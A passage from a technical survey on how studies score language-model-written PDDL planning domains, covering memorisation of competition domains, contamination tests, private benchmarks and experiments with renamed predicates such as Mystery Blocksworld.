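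In studies that don't supply the predicates, the model usually writes the problem file too, so the scores reflect errors in both the domain and the problem file. Writing one action in an otherwise correct domain is also much easier than writing all the actions.

Scores also depend on how a study handles invalid files. Huang and colleagues corrected by hand any syntax errors that remained after the model's last attempt, so their solvability scores describe only domains that parse. In *ALPSBench*, a domain that doesn't parse counts as a failure, which lowers every later score.

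Studies may also apply different rules to the same kind of result. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which derives domains from demonstrations of robot tasks, counts a problem as solvable even if the plan is empty. An empty plan means the goal already holds at the start, which usually indicates an error in the problem file. The paper reports the number of empty plans separately, so readers can subtract them.

Similar results can look very different under different scoring rules. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, GPT-5 mini averaged 71 percent on HDE with both kinds of feedback and search, but in *ALPSBench* only 4 or 5 of its 16 domains (25 to 31 percent) were equivalent. The 71 percent is an average of graded scores. Only 21 percent of those runs had a perfect score, which is close to the *ALPSBench* result.

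## Known competition domains and newly written ones

A score also depends on whether the language model's training data included the test domain. Many studies use domains from the International Planning Competition (IPC), such as Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics. If a model can recall a domain's published file, its score is weaker evidence of how well the model would describe an unfamiliar world in PDDL.

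### Why models know the competition domains

People have been copying IPC domains into software repositories, papers and course material since the competition began in 1998. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* notes that many papers and popular web resources cover classic domains such as Blocksworld and Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun and colleagues explain that researchers reuse the IPC domains so heavily because few other PDDL datasets are public. They report that chatbots now often reproduce all of Blocksworld or Grippers without being explicitly asked to. They cite *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) for the concern that memorisation inflates scores.

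AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom confirm that a model was trained on a particular file. A model trained on many slightly different copies of Blocksworld may also learn the usual rules without memorizing any one file, and then write a version that matches none of the copies exactly.

Knowing a domain already helps a model most when the description is incomplete. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* uses two descriptions of Blocksworld, and the shorter one explains one action only as the robot picking up a block from the table. In the reference domain, the block must also have nothing on top of it and the robot's hand must be empty. A model that knows Blocksworld can add both preconditions from memory. With an equally short description of a new domain, it would have to infer the missing preconditions from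 the list of predicates and common sense.

### How recall affects each measure

Text similarity and component F1 favour recall most directly, since a model that reproduces the reference gets a perfect score on both. The behavioural measures, HDE and EW, also favour it, because a copy has the same plans and random walks as the reference and so scores perfectly. All these measures are computed from the finished file alone, so none can show whether the model remembered the domain or worked it out.

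A model may also remember a different version of a domain from the one the researchers use as their reference, which can raise some scores and lower others. The Grippers domain that Mahdavi and colleagues reproduce lets a robot "move" to the room it is already in, which the one-gripper robot domain forbids. If a model writes the robot domain with the Grippers rule for moving, its shortest plans still work in the reference and its precondition F1 is 0.89, but its EW score can be as low as 0.24, as with the earlier copy that allowed same-room moves.

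### Detecting memorised text

Hu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised the domains in *TEXT2WORLD*. Their test works as follows:

1. Take the first 20 tokens of a reference domain. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.
2. Ask GPT-4 to write the rest of the file.
3. Ignore PDDL keywords and variables, since these are similar in most files.
4. Compare GPT-4's text with the reference in runs of ten tokens, called 10-grams. Two runs match if they differ in at most four places.
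5. Calculate a contamination rate from the matches.

The matching rule comes from Meta's paper on its Llama 2 models. Meta could search its own training data for the test questions. Hu and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's training data, so they could test only what the model reproduced.

Suppose GPT-4 received the opening of the one-gripper robot domain and continued with the published Grippers domain. If each remaining word counts as one token, these are two of the runs that the program would compare:

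| Robot domain | Grippers | Same? |
|---|---|---|
| at | at | Yes |
| at-robot | at-robby | No |
| free | free | Yes |
| carry | carry | Yes |
| at | at | Yes |
| free | free | Yes |
| drop | drop | Yes |
| ball | robot | No |
| room | obj | No |
| carry | room | No |

Four words differ, so the runs barely count as a match. The test misses paraphrased domains. If the robot domain used "empty" for "free", six words would differ and the runs would no longer match, although the rules would be the same and GPT-4's memory of Grippers would be just as useful.

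The average contamination rate was 0.04 for *TEXT2WORLD* and 0.47 for the domains in two earlier studies. One of those studies, by Guan and colleagues, used the competition domains Logistics and Tyreworld. The large difference suggests that GPT-4 could recite much less of *TEXT2WORLD* than of the earlier domains.

However, a low rate doesn't prove that a domain was absent from the training data. Hu and colleagues collected their files from public repositories and planning competitions, so many of them could have been in GPT-4's training data. The first 20 tokens may contain little more than the domain's name and requirement flags, and a model trained on a file may fail to reproduce it from so short a prompt. The training data may also include private code that outsiders can't check. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that PDDL is too widespread for them to rule out contamination completely.

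GPT-4 could also have memorised a few domains despite the low average. If it reproduced four of the 103 domains perfectly and nothing from the rest, the rate would still be 0.04. The result also does not apply to other models. *TEXT2WORLD* has been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on the benchmark itself.

False alarms are also possible, because people who write PDDL tend to choose the same names for common actions and facts, so a model can match part of a file it has never seen. In the example, GPT-4 would match ten tokens of the robot domain by reproducing a different file from memory.

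### Scores on known and new domains

Another approach is to compare how well the same models do on known and new domains. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* used two classic competition domains, three obscure domains that appear in only a few papers or repositories, and three designed by the researchers. Its appendix marks only two of the researchers' domains, bloxorz and checkers, as absent from the models' training data. The third, flow, may date from before the models' training ended, so it could have been in that data.

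The table gives the models' average HDE scores without feedback, as percentages. The third column shows how many parameters each action takes.

| Domain | Origin | Parameters per action | DeepSeek | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocks | Competition | 1 to 2 | 59 | 46 | 80 |
| miconic | Competition | 2 | 65 | 75 | 72 |
| hiking | Obscure | 2 | 68 | 65 | 75 |
| pacman-63 | Obscure | 2 | 24 | 37 | 19 |
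| pacman-72 | Obscure | 1 to 2 | 72 | 81 | 65 |
| flow | Researchers' own | 2 to 3 | 33 | 0 | 42 |
| bloxorz | New | 5 to 7 | 31 | 59 | 40 |
| checkers | New | 3 to 5 | 1 | 4 | 42 |

The hiking domain has only two actions and is not the competition's Hiking domain, which involves tents and cars.

All three models did better on the competition domains than on the new ones, by an average of 46 points for DeepSeek, 29 for GPT-5 nano and 35 for GPT-5 mini. Memorization is a plausible cause. GPT-4 also had lower error rates on competition domains in Guan and colleagues' study.

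But the new domains may simply be harder. Their actions take three to seven parameters, compared with at most two in the competition domains, and more parameters give the model more ways to write a wrong term. If the types allow every combination, there are four ways to fill a two-argument predicate from two parameters and 49 ways from seven. The new domains may also use less conventional predicates, which would be harder to guess from a short description even if the model remembered no PDDL files.

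Scores can vary widely for reasons that probably have little to do with familiarity. The two Pac-Man domains are both obscure, and both have two actions with at most two parameters, yet every model scored at least 44 points higher on pacman-72 than on pacman-63. That difference is about as large as the biggest gap between competition and new domains. Since each of those groups has only two domains, the choice of domains could account for much of the gap between them.

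The models did about as well on two obscure domains, hiking and pacman-72, as on the competition domains. This also doesn't fit the simple explanation that scores rise with the number of copies on the web. A few copies may be enough for a model to learn a domain, or these two may be easy.

The models also did not simply reproduce known files from memory. The reference for blocks is the familiar version of Blocksworld with four actions, so an exact copy would score 100 percent, but only 8 of the 60 runs on blocks reached that score without feedback. Even a small error can prevent a perfect score. For example, if picking up a block doesn't delete the fact that it is clear, the robot can stack the block on itself. Across both competition domains, 21 of 120 runs were perfect, compared with 7 of 120 on the two new domains. If memory helped, it mostly supplied parts of the domain.

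Feedback from the reference changed the comparison between the competition domains and the new ones. The next table shows average results using search for the two competition domains and for the two new ones, first with no feedback and then with both failed plans and landmarks as feedback.

| Model | Competition, no feedback | New, no feedback | Competition, with feedback | New, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
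| DeepSeek | 62 | 16 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 60.5 | 31.5 | 72 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76 | 41 | 71 | 75 |

The gap between known and new domains almost disappeared for GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed for GPT-5 mini, but stayed nearly the same for DeepSeek. Some of the gain on new domains came from partial credit. GPT-5 nano's average on checkers rose from 4 to 50 percent without any perfect runs. GPT-5 mini's improvement is more convincing, because its perfect runs on the two new domains rose from 0 to 11 out of 40.

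These results are consistent with a role for memory, since feedback can supply rules that a model would otherwise have to remember. But the new domains may also simply be harder, and feedback would help with difficult rules whatever made them difficult. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need known and new domains with similar numbers of actions, parameters and unstated rules. Even this might not be enough. Tantakoun and colleagues point out that a domain that is trivial for human engineers can be very hard for a language model, and vice versa, depending on how the description relates to the model's training.

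A new file may also describe a familiar world. Bloxorz and checkers are the names of existing games, so the models may have learned the games' rules even if their training data contained no PDDL version. A test on new files can rule out copying, but it can't exclude a model's general knowledge of how robots, parcels or games work. Excluding it would be undesirable anyway, because this knowledge is part of what makes language models useful for writing domains.

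### Changing a familiar domain

Mahdavi and colleagues thought that GPT-4 might already have seen their nine public domains, so they made a modified version of Grippers that no model could have seen. Comparing results on the two versions would help isolate the effect of memory if both were equally difficult, but it is hard to judge whether they are because the paper doesn't explain what changed.

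The table compares the two versions. Each pair gives the percentage of tasks solved and the EW score, and each number is the best of four runs.

| Method | Original Grippers | Modified Grippers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 writes the plan, reasoning step by step | 60 | 30 |
| Single chain | 10, 0.39 | 30, 0.35 |
| Tree search | 100, 1.00 | 70, 0.72 |
| Tree search with a draft domain first | 100, 1.00 | 100, 1.00 |

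Three of the five methods solved more tasks in the original, one solved more in the modified version, and one solved every task in both. Tree search produced a correct domain in three of its four runs on the original and one of four on the modified version. This fits the idea that familiarity helps, but the samples are small. If the two versions were equally hard and four of the eight runs succeeded, at least three of the successes would be on the original 24 percent of the time by chance.

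Models also needed to rely on memory less than in many other studies, because the descriptions were more complete. GPT-4 translated the original PDDL files into English, and the researchers then checked and edited the results. The Grippers description therefore lists the preconditions and effects of every action, so a model could write most of the domain without having seen it before.

On the original Grippers, GPT-4 mistakenly left the robot out of the predicate "free". The 1998 competition version has only one robot, and its "free" takes only the gripper. GPT-4 may have reproduced that older version from memory, although it could also have made the same simplification independently.

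A more direct test would change one rule, state the change in the description, and check whether the model writes the usual rule anyway. The right measure depends on what the new rule does. For example, if the description lets the robot pick up balls from any room, the correct domain is now Version A, which lacks the precondition that the robot be in the same room as the ball. A model that relies on memory would write the original domain instead.

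End-to-end success would not reveal the mistake, because the usual four-action plan for fetching a ball still works in version A. The reference-plan test would detect it, because the model's domain doesn't allow the new two-action plan. With one plan from each domain, graded HDE would be 0.5. EW would again be 0.63 for walks of up to three actions, because swapping the two domains doesn't affect the score.

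If the new rule forbids something that the usual domain allows, a model that writes the usual rule produces an over-permissive domain, which can pass both solvability and the reference-plan test. A study that adds some restrictions and removes others therefore needs measures that check both directions, such as HDE or EW. It should also report how often the model writes the old rule, because a low score alone could come from an unrelated error.

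### Keeping test domains unseen

The most direct way to keep a model from relying on recall is to write new domains. For *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun and colleagues required each of their 24 domains to have its own planning dynamics, though the domains could still use common names such as "pick-up". Writing new domains is slow, and people had to revise the medium-difficulty ones extensively. Generating new problem files takes much less work, but a model can still recall the domain itself. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* has a program that generates new problem files for each of its domains.

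A newly written domain is no longer unseen once its file enters a model's training data. Tantakoun and colleagues therefore propose publishing the plain-text descriptions and keeping the reference domains private. Researchers would submit their generated domains to a server, which would evaluate them and return the scores. The server was still in development when the paper came out.

Outsiders can't check private references for mistakes or use them to test a new measure. The scores can also reveal the references' contents if the server allows repeated submissions. For example, someone could submit version A's pick action, add the precondition that the robot is in the same room, and see the F1 score for that action's preconditions rise from 0.80 to 1.00. Limiting the number of submissions or returning less precise scores would make this harder.

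ALPSQA, the other half of *ALPSBench*, creates a further risk. It tests whether models can find faults in an action, and it gives them the PDDL for the rest of the domain. Its questions cover all eight medium-difficulty domains, and the researchers sent them to OpenAI's models through the company's own service. That doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them, but if the questions become public, so will the reference domains for those eight tests.

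Tantakoun and colleagues also plan to add watermarks, which are distinctive patterns placed in a file. If a model reproduced one, that would suggest it had trained on the file. Before accepting results from a new model, they would run the same kind of 10-gram test Hu and colleagues used. Watermarks can reveal exposure only after it has happened, and a model could learn a domain's rules without reproducing the watermark.

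One recommendation is to add new domains regularly, as the International Planning Competition (IPC) does. The main argument for keeping familiar domains is that they allow comparisons across years. If each year's models face different domains, a higher score may only mean that the new test is easier. But later models have had more chances to train on a fixed test, so a rising score may partly reflect exposure to it.

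Researchers can reduce both problems by running the same models on some old domains as well as the new ones. They can also test older models, if still available, on the new domains. If a new model improves by about the same amount on both sets, exposure is a less likely explanation for its progress.

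## Domains with renamed predicates and actions

Researchers can also disguise a familiar domain by replacing the names of its predicates and actions with unrelated words or random strings, which they call obfuscation. This takes much less work than writing a new domain. The renamed domain keeps its structure because each action still requires and changes the same facts. The best-known example is Mystery Blocksworld from PlanBench, a benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "holding" becomes "pain", and "on" becomes "craves".

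Here is the robot's pick action with its original names, then with Mystery-style words, then with arbitrary symbols:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at-robot ?r) (free))
  :effect (and (carry ?b) (not (at ?b ?r)) (not (free))))

(:action attack
  :parameters (?b - fruit ?r - cloud)
  :precondition (and (craves ?b ?r) (province ?r) (harmony))
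  :effect (and (pain ?b) (not (craves ?b ?r)) (not (harmony))))

(:action a2
  :parameters (?x - t1 ?y - t2)
  :precondition (and (p1 ?x ?y) (p2 ?y) (p3))
  :effect (and (p4 ?x) (not (p1 ?x ?y)) (not (p3))))
```

If the other actions and the problem files use the same new names, all three domains have the same plans apart from the wording.

### What renaming removes

Renaming makes it harder for a model to recall a published file, because it removes words such as "pick", "free" and "carry" that identify Gripper. But it also removes the ordinary meaning of the words, which any competent modeller would use. Someone who reads that a robot picks up a ball will assume that the robot must be in the same room, even if the description doesn't mention it. After renaming, if the description of "attack" leaves out "province", a modeller has no reason to add it, and the resulting domain has version A's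 fault. A lower score after renaming could therefore mean that the model had relied on memory, or that it lost information it had been using sensibly.

Unrelated words can also mislead. In Mystery Blocksworld, the actions "attack" and "feast" both cause pain, although one would expect this only of "attack". Arbitrary symbols avoid such associations.

An unchanged score is also ambiguous. Suppose the description states that "attack" requires the fruit to crave the cloud, the cloud to be a province, and harmony, and lists every effect in the same way. A model can translate this into PDDL almost word for word, so a high score would show that it translates accurately, but not that it could work out a rule the description leaves unstated.

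### Results on writing plans

Many results on renamed domains come from a different task, in which the model reads a finished PDDL domain and writes the plan itself. This requires keeping track of the state over many steps, whereas a model that writes the domain only has to express each rule once and a planner does the search.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the predicates of Blocksworld while keeping the problems the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with the original names to 40.0 percent with every predicate renamed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

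Renaming reduces planning performance less in stronger models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string in 360 tasks from eight competition domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the original names and 231 with random strings. GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93.

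Renaming did not always hide the domain. Gemini's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. Recognising them had no obvious benefit, since Gemini lost seven tasks in each group. Still, a model that recognises a renamed domain may be able to recall its rules.

Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had language models write Python programs to solve any problem in a given domain. The programs sometimes worked better when the PDDL files used meaningless symbols instead of descriptive names.

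None of these studies measures how well a model writes a domain, and the same model can get very different results on the two tasks.

### Results on writing domains

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) tested both tasks on Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, with 100 problems for each. For domain writing, the model wrote the domain and the problem file, and the plan had to work in the reference domain. The prompts supplied the action names and parameters but no worked examples. The table gives the percentage of problems with a correct plan.

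| Model | Domain writing, usual names | Domain writing, renamed | Plan writing, usual names | Plan writing, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94 | 95 | 96 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 70 | 29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 54 | 86 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 | 98 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 99 | 5 | 9 |

On the renamed domain, GPT-4o wrote no correct plans, but its PDDL files led to correct plans for 70 problems. Its plan-writing score would badly underestimate its ability to write domains.

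When predicates and actions were renamed, GPT-4o lost 19 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 30, but o3-mini was robust. Huang and Zhang conclude that models able to write PDDL are robust to renaming, but these results better support their narrower claim that renaming does less harm to domain writing than to plan writing.

Even o3-mini's result applies only to descriptions that listed every precondition and effect of every action. With the usual names, GPT-4o's score fell from 89 to 67 percent when a less explicit description stated the rules in more ordinary sentences, and to 60 percent when the description read like something a user might write. The researchers did not make these less explicit versions for Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed domain.

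The problems also differed in size between the two conditions. The renamed ones came from PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, according to Corrêa and colleagues. The problems with the usual names had up to 15 blocks, according to *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used the same collection. The smaller problems probably made the renamed condition easier, so the table may understate the harm from renaming.

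When Kagitha and colleagues increased the number of blocks from 10 to 50, the accuracy of plans from directly generated PDDL fell by no more than 20 percent, while the accuracy of plans that the language models wrote themselves fell to zero.

Smaller problems may also explain part of Gemma 2 9B's jump from 10 to 99 percent. Another possibility is that the model wrote a faulty version of Blocksworld from memory when the names were familiar, but followed the description when they were strange. With the familiar names, the planner found a plan for 61 of its problems, but only 10 plans were correct.

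### Where the renamed domains went wrong

GPT-4o mini's results show that solvability can understate the effect of renaming. The planner found plans for 66 problems with the usual names and 36 with the new ones, a drop of a little under half. End-to-end success fell much further, from 59 problems to 5, as 31 of the 36 plans from the renamed files failed in the reference domain.

Huang and Zhang examined 20 of GPT-4o mini's failures on Mystery Blocksworld and found errors in all 20 domains but in only one problem file.

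GPT-4o's failures also suggest that renaming makes domains harder to write. The comparison is between the explicit descriptions of Mystery Blocksworld and the natural descriptions of ordinary Blocksworld, with 20 failures examined for each:

| Error found | Usual names, natural description | Renamed, explicit description |
|---|---|---|
| Any domain error | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong precondition | 0 | 13 |
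| Wrong effect | 2 | 14 |
| Any problem-file error | 18 | 0 |

GPT-4o failed on 40 problems in the first condition and 30 in the second. If the samples are representative, about 4 of its 100 attempts with the usual names failed with a faulty domain, compared with about 24 of the renamed ones. The description style also differs, but explicit descriptions should make the domain easier to write, so they are unlikely to explain the increase. Huang and Zhang see the similar pattern of errors in the two conditions as a sign of robustness, an interpretation that fits GPT-4o mini's figures better than GPT-4o's.

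Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation*, used the same explicit descriptions with models that people can download. When a file failed, a program looked up the relevant part of a PDDL manual to help the model repair it. These are the results for one version of the method:

| Model | Parse rate, usual names (%) | Parse rate, renamed (%) | End-to-end success, usual names (%) | End-to-end success, renamed (%) |
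|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96 | 56 | 86 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44 | 22 | 32 | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick's lower success rate came mostly from files that didn't parse. Of the files that did parse, 90 percent led to a correct plan with the usual names and 88 percent with the new ones. In the three other versions of the method, this share was 91 to 93 percent with the usual names and 69 to 78 percent with the new ones. Renaming seems to have caused both more invalid files and more errors in the valid ones. None of the files Qwen3 8B wrote with the new names led to a correct plan, even those that parsed.

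Other research on the same collection leaves out the renamed domain. Kagitha and colleagues tested their repair methods on Blocksworld, Logistics and Barman with the usual names, and the 2026 version of the study used Blocksworld, Logistics, Sokoban and CoinCollector. Their results can't show whether repair works as well with unfamiliar names.

### How much names convey in new domains

The models tested in *ALPSBench* did about as well with only action names and parameters as they did with one-line descriptions added, even though the domains were new to them. Average effect F1 after repair was 0.3 to 1.6 points higher without the descriptions, depending on the pipeline.

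The robot domain shows why names can be informative. Four terms can appear in the pick action: at(b,r), at-robot(r), free and carry(b). If all preconditions are positive, each term either is a precondition or isn't, which gives 16 combinations. The action can also add each term, delete it or leave it unchanged, which gives 81 combinations of effects. The parameters and predicates therefore allow 16 × 81 = 1,296 actions. Someone who knows what "pick", "free" and "carry" mean can find the right one quickly, but someone given "attack", "harmony" and "pain" needs a description that states the rules.

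However, the models in *ALPSBench* always had the domain summary and the predicates too, so the result doesn't show how well they would do with the action names alone. In the firefighter domain by Tantakoun and colleagues, for example, the summary explains that a firefighter carrying debris can't move until they put it down.

### Scoring a renamed domain

Renaming doesn't affect measures of behaviour if the scoring program translates the names consistently. A correct renamed robot domain still passes end-to-end tests and scores 1 on HDE and EW, and a renamed version A fails in the same way as before. If a model receives a description of "attack" but calls the action "pick", every plan that uses the action will fail until someone matches the two names. Researchers should record such cases separately, because using the original name suggests that the model recognised the domain.

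Term-by-term scores also stay the same if the reference uses the new names. A literal comparison with the original penalises the new names, as it did when "carry" became "holding". Effect F1 would be 0 and precondition F1 would be 0.17, because the only match would be the precondition against moving to the same room, which contains no predicate.

Text similarity can change even when both files use the new names. Suppose a model writes the ball's location where the robot's should be in the pick action. Correcting the term takes five character edits with the original names, seven with the Mystery-style names and four with the arbitrary symbols. These counts differ only because the names are spelled differently.

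### Separating recall from meaning

To separate the two effects, researchers could test both old and new structures, each with plain and meaningless names. An old structure comes from a well-known domain, and a new one comes from a domain written for the test. Here are some invented end-to-end scores:

| Structure | Plain names (%) | Meaningless names (%) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 60 | 30 |
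| New | 70 | 55 | 15 |

The model can't have memorised the new domains, so the 15-point fall there measures the effect of removing meaning from the names. If meaning is equally useful in the old domains, losing it accounts for 15 of the 30 points lost there, and the other 15 come from losing recall that depends on the names. With meaningless names, the model still scores 5 points higher on the old domains, which could be because it recognises their structures or because the new domains are harder.

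This calculation, like any comparison of known and new domains, works only if the two sets are similarly difficult. The scores must also be far enough from 0 and 100 percent to show differences. Results from a model like o3-mini, which scored 94 and 95 percent on the two versions of Blocksworld, would provide little evidence about either effect.

If the descriptions leave out rules that only the original names suggest, nobody could write the renamed domain reliably. But if they list every precondition and effect, the names may hardly matter. A useful compromise is to state all the rules in ordinary sentences, such as "only one fruit can be in pain at a time", and let the model turn them into preconditions and effects.

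Each domain should have the same problem files under both sets of names, unlike in the comparison by Huang and Zhang. Researchers should also try several sets of meaningless names, in case one is misleading. Another version could use plain names from a different setting, for example by replacing a robot that collects balls from rooms with a nurse who collects samples from wards. This would preserve most of the meaning while removing the familiar words, although a model might still recognise the structure.

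No published study appears to have used this full design for domain writing. The closest is *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), which adds constraints to Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld and tests models that write plans as well as models that write PDDL. But the constraints also make the problems harder, and on large Blocksworld problems with the usual names, they reduced the performance of the stronger DeepSeek models by more than 50 percent. Most of the domain also stays the same, so a model could still recall the rest of Blocksworld.

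*ALPSBench* could supply the new structures, but its rules exclude cryptic names, so researchers would have to make the renamed copies themselves.
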